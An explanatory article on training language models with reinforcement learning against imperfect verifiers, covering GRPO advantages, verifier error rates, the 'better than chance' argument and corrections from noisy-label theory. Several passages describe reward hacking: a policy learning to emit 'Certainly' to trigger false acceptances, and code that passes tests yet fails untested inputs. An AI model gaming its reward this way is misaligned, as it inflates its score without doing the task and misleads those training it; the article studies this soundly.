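# How accurate a verifier must be for reinforcement learning to help

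## Training a model against a verifier that makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards from an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, software decides whether to accept the result, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function. The method became widely known after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported training a model on rule-based rewards without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

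The software that checks the model's answers, called the verifier, makes mistakes. It may reject a right answer in an unfamiliar notation, or accept a program that fails on untested inputs. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so the model can learn from its mistakes. Better verification tends to cost more. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a state-of-the-art language model may be too expensive to use as the verifier, which makes smaller models and simple program analysers attractive. Anyone who trains a model this way therefore has to decide how accurate the verifier needs to be.

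### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of training into four steps. First, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt by random sampling. Second, the verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Third, the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Fourth, it updates the model's parameters to raise the probability of answers that scored above the average and lower the probability of those that scored below it.

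The usual algorithm for the comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), typically needs a second neural network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. An answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

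where rᵢ is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward in its group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16. RLVR does not require GRPO (*Tulu 3* used PPO), but most of the research on verifier errors assumes it.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right. A perfect verifier gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so the mean m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. If the verifier accepts one of the wrong answers by mistake, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. All three accepted answers now have an advantage of +1.29, and the five rejected ones have −0.77. The update will make the wrongly accepted answer more likely instead of less likely, and the advantage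 of each right answer has shrunk by a quarter.

If the verifier instead rejects one of the two right answers and makes no other mistake, the remaining right answer has an advantage of +2.65, while the rejected one falls to −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. Training on this group still pushes the policy towards one right answer, but also pushes it away from the other. Accepting a wrong answer does the most harm on a question so hard that none of the eight answers is right, because the only accepted answer then has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

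*OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative loss for such training, notes that the estimate depends on how one computes the group's standard deviation. The figures above come from dividing by eight inside the square root. Dividing by seven, as statisticians do for a sample, would change +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that dividing by s has the side effect of producing larger advantages for questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their standard deviation is small. Some variants of GRPO leave out this division.

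When the verifier accepts all the answers in a group, or none of them, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model. Under each of four rule-based checkers, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups.

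Two further parts of the standard method limit how far the policy can move. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set ratio in a single round of updates. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Both parts affect how much damage a given amount of verifier error does, although neither distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

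### What does the checking

The simplest verifier is an answer checker. It extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box at the end of the solution, and compares it with a reference answer. *Tulu 3* did this for grade-school word problems by taking the last number in the response. The comparison can reject a correct answer that is written in a different form. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a reference answer (6 − e²)/6e². A checker that compares strings of characters would reject the response 1/e² − 1/6, even though the two are equal.

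For programs, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Failing a sound test shows a real fault, but passing all the tests shows only that the code works on the tested inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses code that passes its tests but fails on omitted inputs as its first example of an error that training reinforces.

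Even formal proof checkers leave room for error. In a language such as Lean, the policy writes a proof that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks step by step. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. If the problem was translated into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

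Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a test suite. For these, a language model can serve as a model judge, which reads the response, with or without a reference answer, and returns a verdict. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use learned reward models, which are similar to model judges, for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task any better. *DeepSeek-R1* did use learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

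Whether a verifier has made a mistake depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants a sound argument, the verifier is wrong to accept a right final answer that the model reached through faulty steps. The true reward is what a perfect verifier would give under the designer's intention, and researchers have to measure it separately from the training reward.

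### Why accuracy is the wrong number

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Youden's index, written J after a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests, is the acceptance rate of right answers minus that of wrong answers:

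J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has J = 0, whatever that rate is. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a verifier because a policy may get very few answers right at the start of training. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 answers are right. A verifier that rejects every answer judges 1,900 of them correctly, so it is 95% accurate. But its J is 0, and in GRPO it gives every answer an advantage of 0.

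A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would accept 95 of the 100 right answers and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. Its accuracy is about 90%, five points below the useless verifier's, and its J is 0.85, but two thirds of the answers it rewards are wrong.

A verifier with such low precision can still be useful for training because GRPO compares answers with one another. On average, a right answer earns a reward of 0.95 here and a wrong one earns 0.10, so right answers still score well above the group's mean. Most accepted answers are wrong only because there are so many wrong answers to begin with. Precision also changes as the policy improves. Once half of the policy's answers are right, the same verifier has a precision of about 90%, even though its error rates and J are unchanged. Theoretical work therefore concentrates on J. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues,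 the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

Real test suites come close to the invented example. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, examined programs that a Qwen model with four billion parameters wrote for TACO, a collection of programming problems. The public tests, the few included in each problem statement, rejected 87.9% of the wrong programs and none of the right ones, which gives a J of about 0.88, but 64.5% of the accepted programs were still wrong. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, public tests had almost the same J, about 0.89, but only 24% of accepted programs were wrong. Most of the difference arises because the model wrote a smaller share of correct programs for TACO. The figures imply that about 6% of its TACO programs were right, compared with a quarter on LiveCodeBench.

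GRPO with the public tests as its reward still improved the model on TACO, raising pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, from 13.62% to 15.89%. But Xu and colleagues think too many of the accepted programs are wrong to reinforce them. Their own method learns only from rejections, and it reached 19.52%. A high J was therefore enough for GRPO to improve the model, but by less than was possible.

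### Random, shared, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same FPR and FNR can make mistakes on completely different answers. Researchers distinguish several patterns of error.

A verifier's errors are random if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might reverse each verdict with a probability of 10%. Experimenters often create random errors by flipping rewards at a fixed rate, because the false positive and false negative rates then stay constant as the policy changes.

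A verifier can make the same error on many answers to a question. For example, if the answer key lists 21 for a problem whose solution is 12, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that problem. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on answers to the same question, whereas independent errors would have a correlation of zero. Part of this correlation may come from question difficulty, since a hard question can raise the error rate for all of its answers even if the errors are otherwise independent.

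A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made their verifier reject correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical typesetting code. A policy can learn to avoid these rejections by writing its formulas another way, which lowers the false negative rate during training even though the verifier hasn't changed.

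An exploitable error is a systematic false positive triggered by a property that the policy can learn to produce. In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", whether or not the answer was correct. If few answers contain the word at first, the FPR starts low. But every answer that contains it is rewarded, so training can make the word more common and raise the FPR.

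These classes overlap. The error from the misprinted answer key is both shared and systematic. Plesner and colleagues sometimes reversed the test results for an entire group at random, which produced errors that were shared but not systematic. Exploitable errors are always systematic, but the policy can't exploit many systematic errors, either because they withhold reward or because it never produces what triggers them.

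### Three meanings of "helps"

When researchers report that training with an imperfect verifier helped, they may mean that the trained model beats its starting point, that it matches clean training (the same run with an error-free verifier), or that its true reward does not peak and then fall. A run can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so later sections specify which of them each experiment measured.

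Improving on the untrained model is the easiest test to pass, and passing it can be weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a mathematics model from the Qwen family gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Models from two other families gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. Whether training appears to help also depends on the score used. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Xu and colleagues found that GRPO with public tests raised the four-billion-parameter model's success on a single attempt from 25.0% to 37.2%. With 512 attempts per problem, however, the trained model solved 48.5% of the problems, fewer than the 51.1%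 solved by the untrained model.

Matching clean training is a stricter standard than improving on the starting model. In a run by Plesner and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model started with a score of 0.487 on held-out programming problems, measured by running the tests. It peaked at 0.704 when a small model judge supplied the training reward, which was a large improvement, but at 0.900 when the reward came from error-free test results. The comparison also depends on when training stops. Egashira and colleagues call a run delayed if its true reward stays below that of clean training but eventually reaches a similar value, and a plateau if it settles lower. A short experiment cannot always distinguish the two.

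The third meaning concerns how the true reward changes during training. It can fall while the verifier reward rises, which Egashira and colleagues call collapse if the fall is lasting. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of a policy's answers and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are both right and accepted. Later it accepts 70%, but half of those are wrong. The training reward has risen by 20 points, while the share of answers both right and accepted has dropped to 35%. Moya and colleagues show that, if a verifier never rejects a right answer, correctness falls whenever the loss from the growing share of wrong answers among the accepted ones outweighs the gain from more acceptances.

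They also prove that the prompts, answers and verdicts recorded in training are not enough to determine whether any accepted answers are wrong. That requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers. The true reward can also fall for reasons other than verifier errors. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505 when it trained on error-free test results. A decline under an imperfect verifier is therefore evidence against that verifier only if the reward falls less in training with error-free verdicts.

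## The argument that better than chance is enough

Rad and colleagues argue that a verifier only has to be better than chance. If it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, so that J is above 0, training with GRPO drives the share of wrong answers towards zero. The verifier's errors affect how long this takes but not the outcome, which the paper sums up as "rate, not fate". They base this on a mathematical model of training and an experiment on programming problems.

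### From one prompt to one equation

A language model can write an enormous number of answers to a prompt, but many are the same solution in different words, so Rad and colleagues group them into a few recurring kinds, such as a standard method or a common mistake. Training then resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which of several slot machines pays best. Each kind of answer is either right or wrong. The policy gives the wrong kinds a total probability of p, so its accuracy on the prompt is 1 − p.

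The first step is to find how much better right answers score than wrong ones. The verifier accepts right answers at the rate 1 − FNR and wrong answers at the rate FPR. Its overall acceptance rate q is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − J × p

Rewards that are 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise have a standard deviation of

σ(p) = √(q(1 − q))

In a large group, an accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ(p) and a rejected answer has −q/σ(p). Acceptance is therefore worth 1/σ(p). An accepted wrong answer gets exactly the same advantage as an accepted right one, so right answers can do better on average only by being accepted more often. J is the difference between the two acceptance rates, and the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is

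gap = J / σ(p)

The second step turns the gap into a change in the policy. Rad and colleagues write p in terms of a logit z, a number that can take any value, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training changes z by the average of each sampled answer's advantage multiplied by the effect of z on the log-probability of that answer. The effect is 1 − p for a wrong answer, which the policy produces with probability p, and −p for a right answer, which it produces with probability 1 − p. The average works out at −p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting a change in z into a change in p brings in another factor of p(1 − p), because a policy that is nearly certain of its answer barely responds to a small change in z. The result is

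dp/dt = −η (J / σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

where t counts training steps and η is the learning rate.

As long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, every factor on the right other than J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 from any starting point between 0 and 1. The model learns.
- If J is 0, the average push is zero. Individual answers still have non-zero advantages, so the policy does change, but the changes don't favour right answers. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population.
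- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1. The model unlearns what it could do, and more training makes it worse. A designer who knew that J was negative could fix this by reversing every verdict.

The threshold is very low. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has a J of only 0.1, yet according to the equation the policy still improves. The threshold also holds for small groups. In any group with mixed verdicts, accepted answers have higher advantages than rejected ones, and J still determines whether right or wrong answers benefit more often.

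With several kinds of right and wrong answers, the equation gains another positive factor, which depends on how evenly the probability is spread among the kinds. This factor changes the speed but not the direction. In the fuller model, when J is positive, the most common kind of right answer displaces the others until only it remains, while the remaining wrong answers spread more evenly over their kinds. Training can therefore raise accuracy but leave the trained model with fewer ways of solving a problem.

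### How much time the errors cost

Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.5. When half of the policy's answers are wrong, the verifier accepts 55% of all answers and σ is 0.497. The gap is 0.5/0.497, or about 1.01. A perfect verifier would accept 50% of the answers, giving a σ of 0.5 and a gap of 2. Learning therefore runs about half as fast as it would with a perfect verifier, which agrees with the paper's rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

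The rule gets worse as the policy improves. When only a tenth of the answers are wrong, the example verifier accepts 75% of all answers, σ is 0.433 and the gap is 1.15. A perfect verifier has a σ of 0.3 and a gap of 3.33, so learning with the example verifier runs at about a third of the clean speed. The table continues the calculation and adds the speeds for groups of eight answers.

| Share of wrong answers (p) | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, example verifier | Speed relative to clean training, large groups | Speed relative to clean training, groups of eight |
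|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 1.15 | 35% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.24 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 31.64 | 1.25 | 4% | 40% |

The slowdown grows because false negatives remove the large advantages that GRPO normally produces when a policy is almost always right. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which normally approaches zero as mistakes become rare. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, the rewards vary even when the policy makes no mistakes, so σ doesn't fall below 0.4 as the policy nears perfect accuracy.

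Rad and colleagues express the difference as two laws for the late stage of training. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as

p ≈ 4 / (η²t²)

whereas with any false negatives it shrinks as

p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt), where σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR))

Training for ten times as long cuts the error a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. Verifier errors of this sort slow training by a factor that grows as wrong answers become rarer. In large groups, the example verifier needs about 2.3 times as many steps as a perfect one to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, about 4.6 times as many to reach 1%, and about 13 times as many to reach 0.1%. False positives alone don't have this effect. A verifier with a J of 0.5 and no false negatives still follows the faster law, and late in training it needs only about 1.4 times as many steps as a perfect one.

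The last column of the table shows why the contrast is weaker in practice. No answer in a group of eight can have an advantage beyond 2.65 in either direction, so even a perfect verifier can't produce the gaps of 10 or 30 that the faster law depends on. Once wrong answers are much rarer than one per group, clean training also slows to the 1/t law, and the example verifier settles at about 40% of the clean speed. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the gap is J itself, so training takes exactly 1/J times as long as clean training at every stage. Gupta and Joshi also say in their survey that J is the exact scaling factor when the algorithm only subtracts the group's average, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

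The same reasoning applies in reverse to hard prompts. When nearly every answer is wrong, a verifier without false positives gives almost all answers the same reward, so a rare accepted answer stands out. False positives make it stand out less. The theory therefore implies that, for a given J, false positives slow learning more on prompts that the policy usually fails, while false negatives slow it more on prompts that the policy usually solves.

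### The programming experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and evaluated it on another 594. They used public and hidden tests to check whether each program was right, then reversed some of the verdicts at random, at the rates shown in the table below. Each run sampled eight programs per problem and lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They switched off the KL penalty so that only the reward would move the policy. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of validation problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

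| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training switched between improving and degrading the model at the threshold the theory predicts. A verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs still improved the model, while one that did slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

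The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about the endpoint. Every setting with a positive J beat the untrained model, but none had caught up with clean training when the runs stopped. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the curves would have ended, and their results are compatible with either a delay or a permanent loss.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. If the rise in the clean run sets the time scale, the model should have lost about half a point over the same number of steps, but it lost 12.6. Rad and colleagues offer a partial explanation. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that ran past the 4,000-token limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers the real J below its nominal value. If so, error rates can change during training even when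 the experimenter fixes their nominal values.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The difference was 1.3 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. The paper connects this to the two late-time laws, but those laws favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse here. A better explanation is that the runs never got near the late stage. The policy began with about 87% wrong answers, and at that point the formula J/σ(p) gives a gap of 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, 0.75 against 0.60, but the order is the same. (These figures treat all problems as equally hard, which they were not.)

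By the same formula, false negatives should do more harm than false positives on prompts where most answers are right. Experiments disagree about which error does more harm. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that false negatives lowered performance faster than false positives did. Rad and colleagues' warning that false positives are "especially dangerous" is therefore safest to apply to prompts that the policy mostly fails.

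### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that any positive J is enough rests on four premises:

- **The chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right.** The derivation gives every kind of wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. If a verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than right ones, training can reinforce that kind while the average J is still positive, which is why Egashira and colleagues warn against judging verifiers by their average error rate.
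- **The error rates stay fixed as the policy changes.** If they move, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the J that matters is the current one. A value measured before training may no longer apply.
- **Training is long and unconstrained.** The policy reaches p = 0 only in the limit of endless training, and a KL penalty stops it short at a point that depends on J. Clipping matters less, since Rad and colleagues show that it has no first-order effect when the steps are small.
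- **The policy produces right answers at least sometimes.** Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if they never appear.

The last of these would matter even if the verifier were perfect. At p = 1, the equation predicts no change in p, whatever the value of J. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can shift probability between kinds of answer that the model already produces but cannot introduce a kind that has zero probability.

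In practice, a language model rarely gives a right answer a probability of exactly zero. The usual problem is that the probability is so small that a finite group of answers often contains no right one. If a policy is right 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain no right answer. Even with a perfect verifier, that policy improves about 450 times more slowly than one that is right half the time. Groups with no right answer are common in real training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which looks for ways to learn from such groups, reports that nearly 45% of groups of 16 answers were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end.

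When every answer in a group is wrong, a perfect verifier gives each one an advantage of zero. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers will give mixed verdicts in 94% of all-wrong groups of eight, and the resulting updates will favour some wrong answers over others. If the verifier's errors are random, these updates cancel out on average, adding noise without pushing the policy towards right answers. J compares how the verifier treats right and wrong answers, so on a prompt where the policy produces only wrong ones, a verifier with a J of 0.9 helps no more than one with a J of 0.1.

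A small experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows how the initial probability of success affects learning. The task was to enter a passcode of three colours. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained policy succeeded in 60% of its attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was changed to red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. GRPO might well have learned the second code after a single lucky attempt, but unlike a person working through the combinations, it kept no record of which ones had failed.

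Real prompts are less isolated than this. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hard mathematics problems that stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right. They then restarted training twice from the same early checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. In one continuation, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved. In the other, the figures were about 118 and 103.

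Because so many problems switched between solved and unsolved, in both directions, some of the jumps are probably luck. A problem that the model solves in 1% of its attempts would count as solved in about half of such tests. But the model also made net gains on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 problems in a validation set called Math-Beyond that were unsolved at the restart, an average of 12 became solvable in one continuation and about 8 in the other, while about 5 previously solved problems became unsolved in each. The model received no reward for these problems, so any real gain on them must have come from training on others. The equation leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. A prompt that starts with no right answers in its groups may therefore get some later if training is working on other prompts.

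Changing the algorithm can also help. When every answer in a group was wrong, Zhu and colleagues gave the answers unequal advantages, with larger penalties for those in which the model's uncertainty was concentrated near the beginning. They theorise that the policy can change course most easily at these early points of uncertainty. The method raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 6.6 on the 2025 AIME. However, if the verifier mistakenly accepts even one of the wrong answers, the algorithm reverts to ordinary GRPO and reinforces that answer.

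## What the study of wrong labels in supervised learning adds

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. Since the 1980s, theorists have asked how many of those labels can be wrong before learning fails. A verifier's verdict is also a label, applied to an answer, so their work is relevant to RLVR. Decades before anyone trained a language model with RLVR, they found the condition that J must be above 0. They also showed that the limit is much stricter for errors that are not random.

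### Random flips and malicious errors

The simplest kind of error reverses each label independently with the same probability η. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit Angluin and Laird with showing that learners can tolerate a great deal of this noise. Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that learning remains possible at any η below one half. Their method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A correct rule disagrees with a share η of them, because that many are wrong. A rule that errs on a share ε of the examples disagrees with a share

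η + ε(1 − 2η)

With clean labels, a rule with a 5% error rate disagrees with 5% of the labels and the correct rule with none. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the figures are 41% and 40%, so it takes many more examples to tell which rule is better. If η is the fraction of labels that are wrong, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so here it grows like 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with clean labels, the learner needs about 1.6 times as many examples when 10% of the labels are wrong, 25 times as many at 40%, and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50% the labels are random, and no amount of data is enough.

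If a verifier's false positive and false negative rates both equal η, then J is 1 − 2η, and Angluin and Laird's condition is the same as J > 0. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, allows the two rates to differ. Its condition is that they sum to less than 1, which is again J > 0. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones meets this condition, because its rates sum to 0.9.

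At those rates, however, a classifier has to be trained with a correction for the error rates, which GRPO does not need. Most wrong answers are labeled "right", as are most right answers, so without the correction, the rule that agrees best with the labels is to call every answer right. GRPO only compares answers with one another, so it is enough for the verifier to accept 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

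Kearns and Li studied the worst case instead. In their model, an adversary who knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm replaces each example, with probability β, with anything the adversary chooses. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, this threshold is about 4.8%.

A small case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about only one example, which makes up 5% of the data. If the adversary controls 4.8% of the draws, this example appears with its true label in 95.2% × 5% = 4.8% of all draws. The adversary uses all its draws to show the same example with the opposite label. The learner then sees the two labels equally often and can't tell which rule is correct, however much data it collects. If labels were instead flipped at random 40% of the time, the true label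 would still be in the majority, at 60%.

The tolerable error rate therefore falls from just under 50% to under 5% when the errors are malicious. Leslie Valiant, who introduced this theory of learning, had suggested that learning might be feasible "only with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li think some of their results confirm this.

Massart noise lies between these extremes. The chance of a wrong label may vary from one example to the next but never exceeds some limit below one half. Every example is therefore still more likely to get its true label than a wrong one, so a learner with enough data can identify the correct rule, although doing so efficiently can be much harder than with uniform noise. A verifier that usually accepts one kind of wrong answer violates this condition, even if its average error rate is low.

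In practice, deep networks can tolerate extreme amounts of random label noise. Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, and still obtained more than 90% accuracy. About 89% of the labels were wrong, but because the random labels were spread evenly over ten digits, the correct label was slightly more common (10.9%) than any single wrong one (9.9%).

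### Correcting the errors on average

If the error rates are known, the learner can adjust its loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. For a given prediction, let ℓ₁ be the loss if the true label is positive and ℓ₀ the loss if it is negative. The learner sees only the noisy label. It charges c₁ when that label is positive and c₀ when it is negative, and chooses the two charges so that their averages match the true losses:

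(1 − FNR)c₁ + FNR × c₀ = ℓ₁

FPR × c₁ + (1 − FPR)c₀ = ℓ₀

The solution is

c₁ = [(1 − FPR)ℓ₁ − FNR × ℓ₀] / J

c₀ = [(1 − FNR)ℓ₀ − FPR × ℓ₁] / J

The same algebra works for rewards. Setting ℓ₁ to 1 and ℓ₀ to 0, the true rewards for right and wrong answers, gives

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

where r is the verifier's reward. Take the example verifier from the previous section, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. J is 0.5, so an accepted answer earns 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, exactly as they would under a perfect verifier.

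The correction fixes the average reward but makes individual rewards vary more. Dividing by J multiplies the standard deviation by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². For the example verifier, the corrected reward of a right answer has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the verifier instead accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.1. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 4 and a rejected one gets −6. The standard deviation for a right answer rises to about 4.6, while the average rewards of right and wrong answers still differ by only 1. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero. The verifier then accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

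Averaging over many answers reduces the noise, but the number of answers needed grows like 1/J², as Angluin and Laird found for labels. This is worse than the 1/J slowdown in the previous section. That result describes the average update, which predicts training well only if the learning rate is small enough for the noise to cancel. When J is 0.1, training without division by the standard deviation takes ten times as many steps at the same learning rate. If the noise also requires a learning rate ten times smaller, training takes a hundred times as many steps.

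### From labels to rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended the correction to reinforcement learning. They proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples also grows like 1/J² when there are two reward levels. They suggest blending the corrected reward with the raw one, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

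The researchers tested the method on simple control tasks and Atari games. In CartPole, a player earns +1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. At the highest noise level in their comparison, Q-learning scored 56.6 with the noisy rewards, 177.6 with the correction, and 172.1 with the correction when the algorithm had to estimate the error rate. Results on five Atari games were less consistent. At the middle of three noise levels, the correction with estimated rates raised the score in Carnival from 920 to 4,094 but lowered it in Seaquest from 409 to 262.

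These gains do not carry over directly to RLVR. In CartPole, if more than half of the +1 rewards become −1, each extra step lowers the total reward on average, so the best strategy under the noisy reward is to drop the pole at once. This can happen even when J is positive, because the error adds up over the length of the game. RLVR usually gives one reward per answer and subtracts the group's average, which removes any constant offset.

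Rewards with more than two levels can cause a similar reversal. Suppose programs earn 0, 0.5 or 1, and a checker records 60% of perfect programs as 0 but makes no other mistake. Perfect programs then average 0.4, while half-finished programs still get 0.5. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach of Wang and colleagues to continuous rewards and covers noise that changes which policy is best.

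Wang and colleagues' method of estimating error rates is also hard to reuse. Their algorithm collects many rewards for the same action and treats the most common one as the true reward. This works if the errors are drawn independently each time. But a rule-based answer checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3 will reject it on every attempt, so repeating the check doesn't reveal the error.

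*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for language models. The backward correction is the formula above and needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It reweights the terms of the policy update so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as one from a perfect verifier.

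One rate can be enough if each accepted answer gets a weight of FNR and each rejected answer gets a weight of −(1 − FNR). With an FNR of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, whatever the false positive rate. Wrong answers average −J, which is −0.5 for the example verifier. The update pushes down only the wrong answers, and the probability they lose moves to the right answers because the total must stay at 1. The false positive rate affects the size of the push but not its direction. The weights don't grow as J nears 0, because they aren't divided by J.

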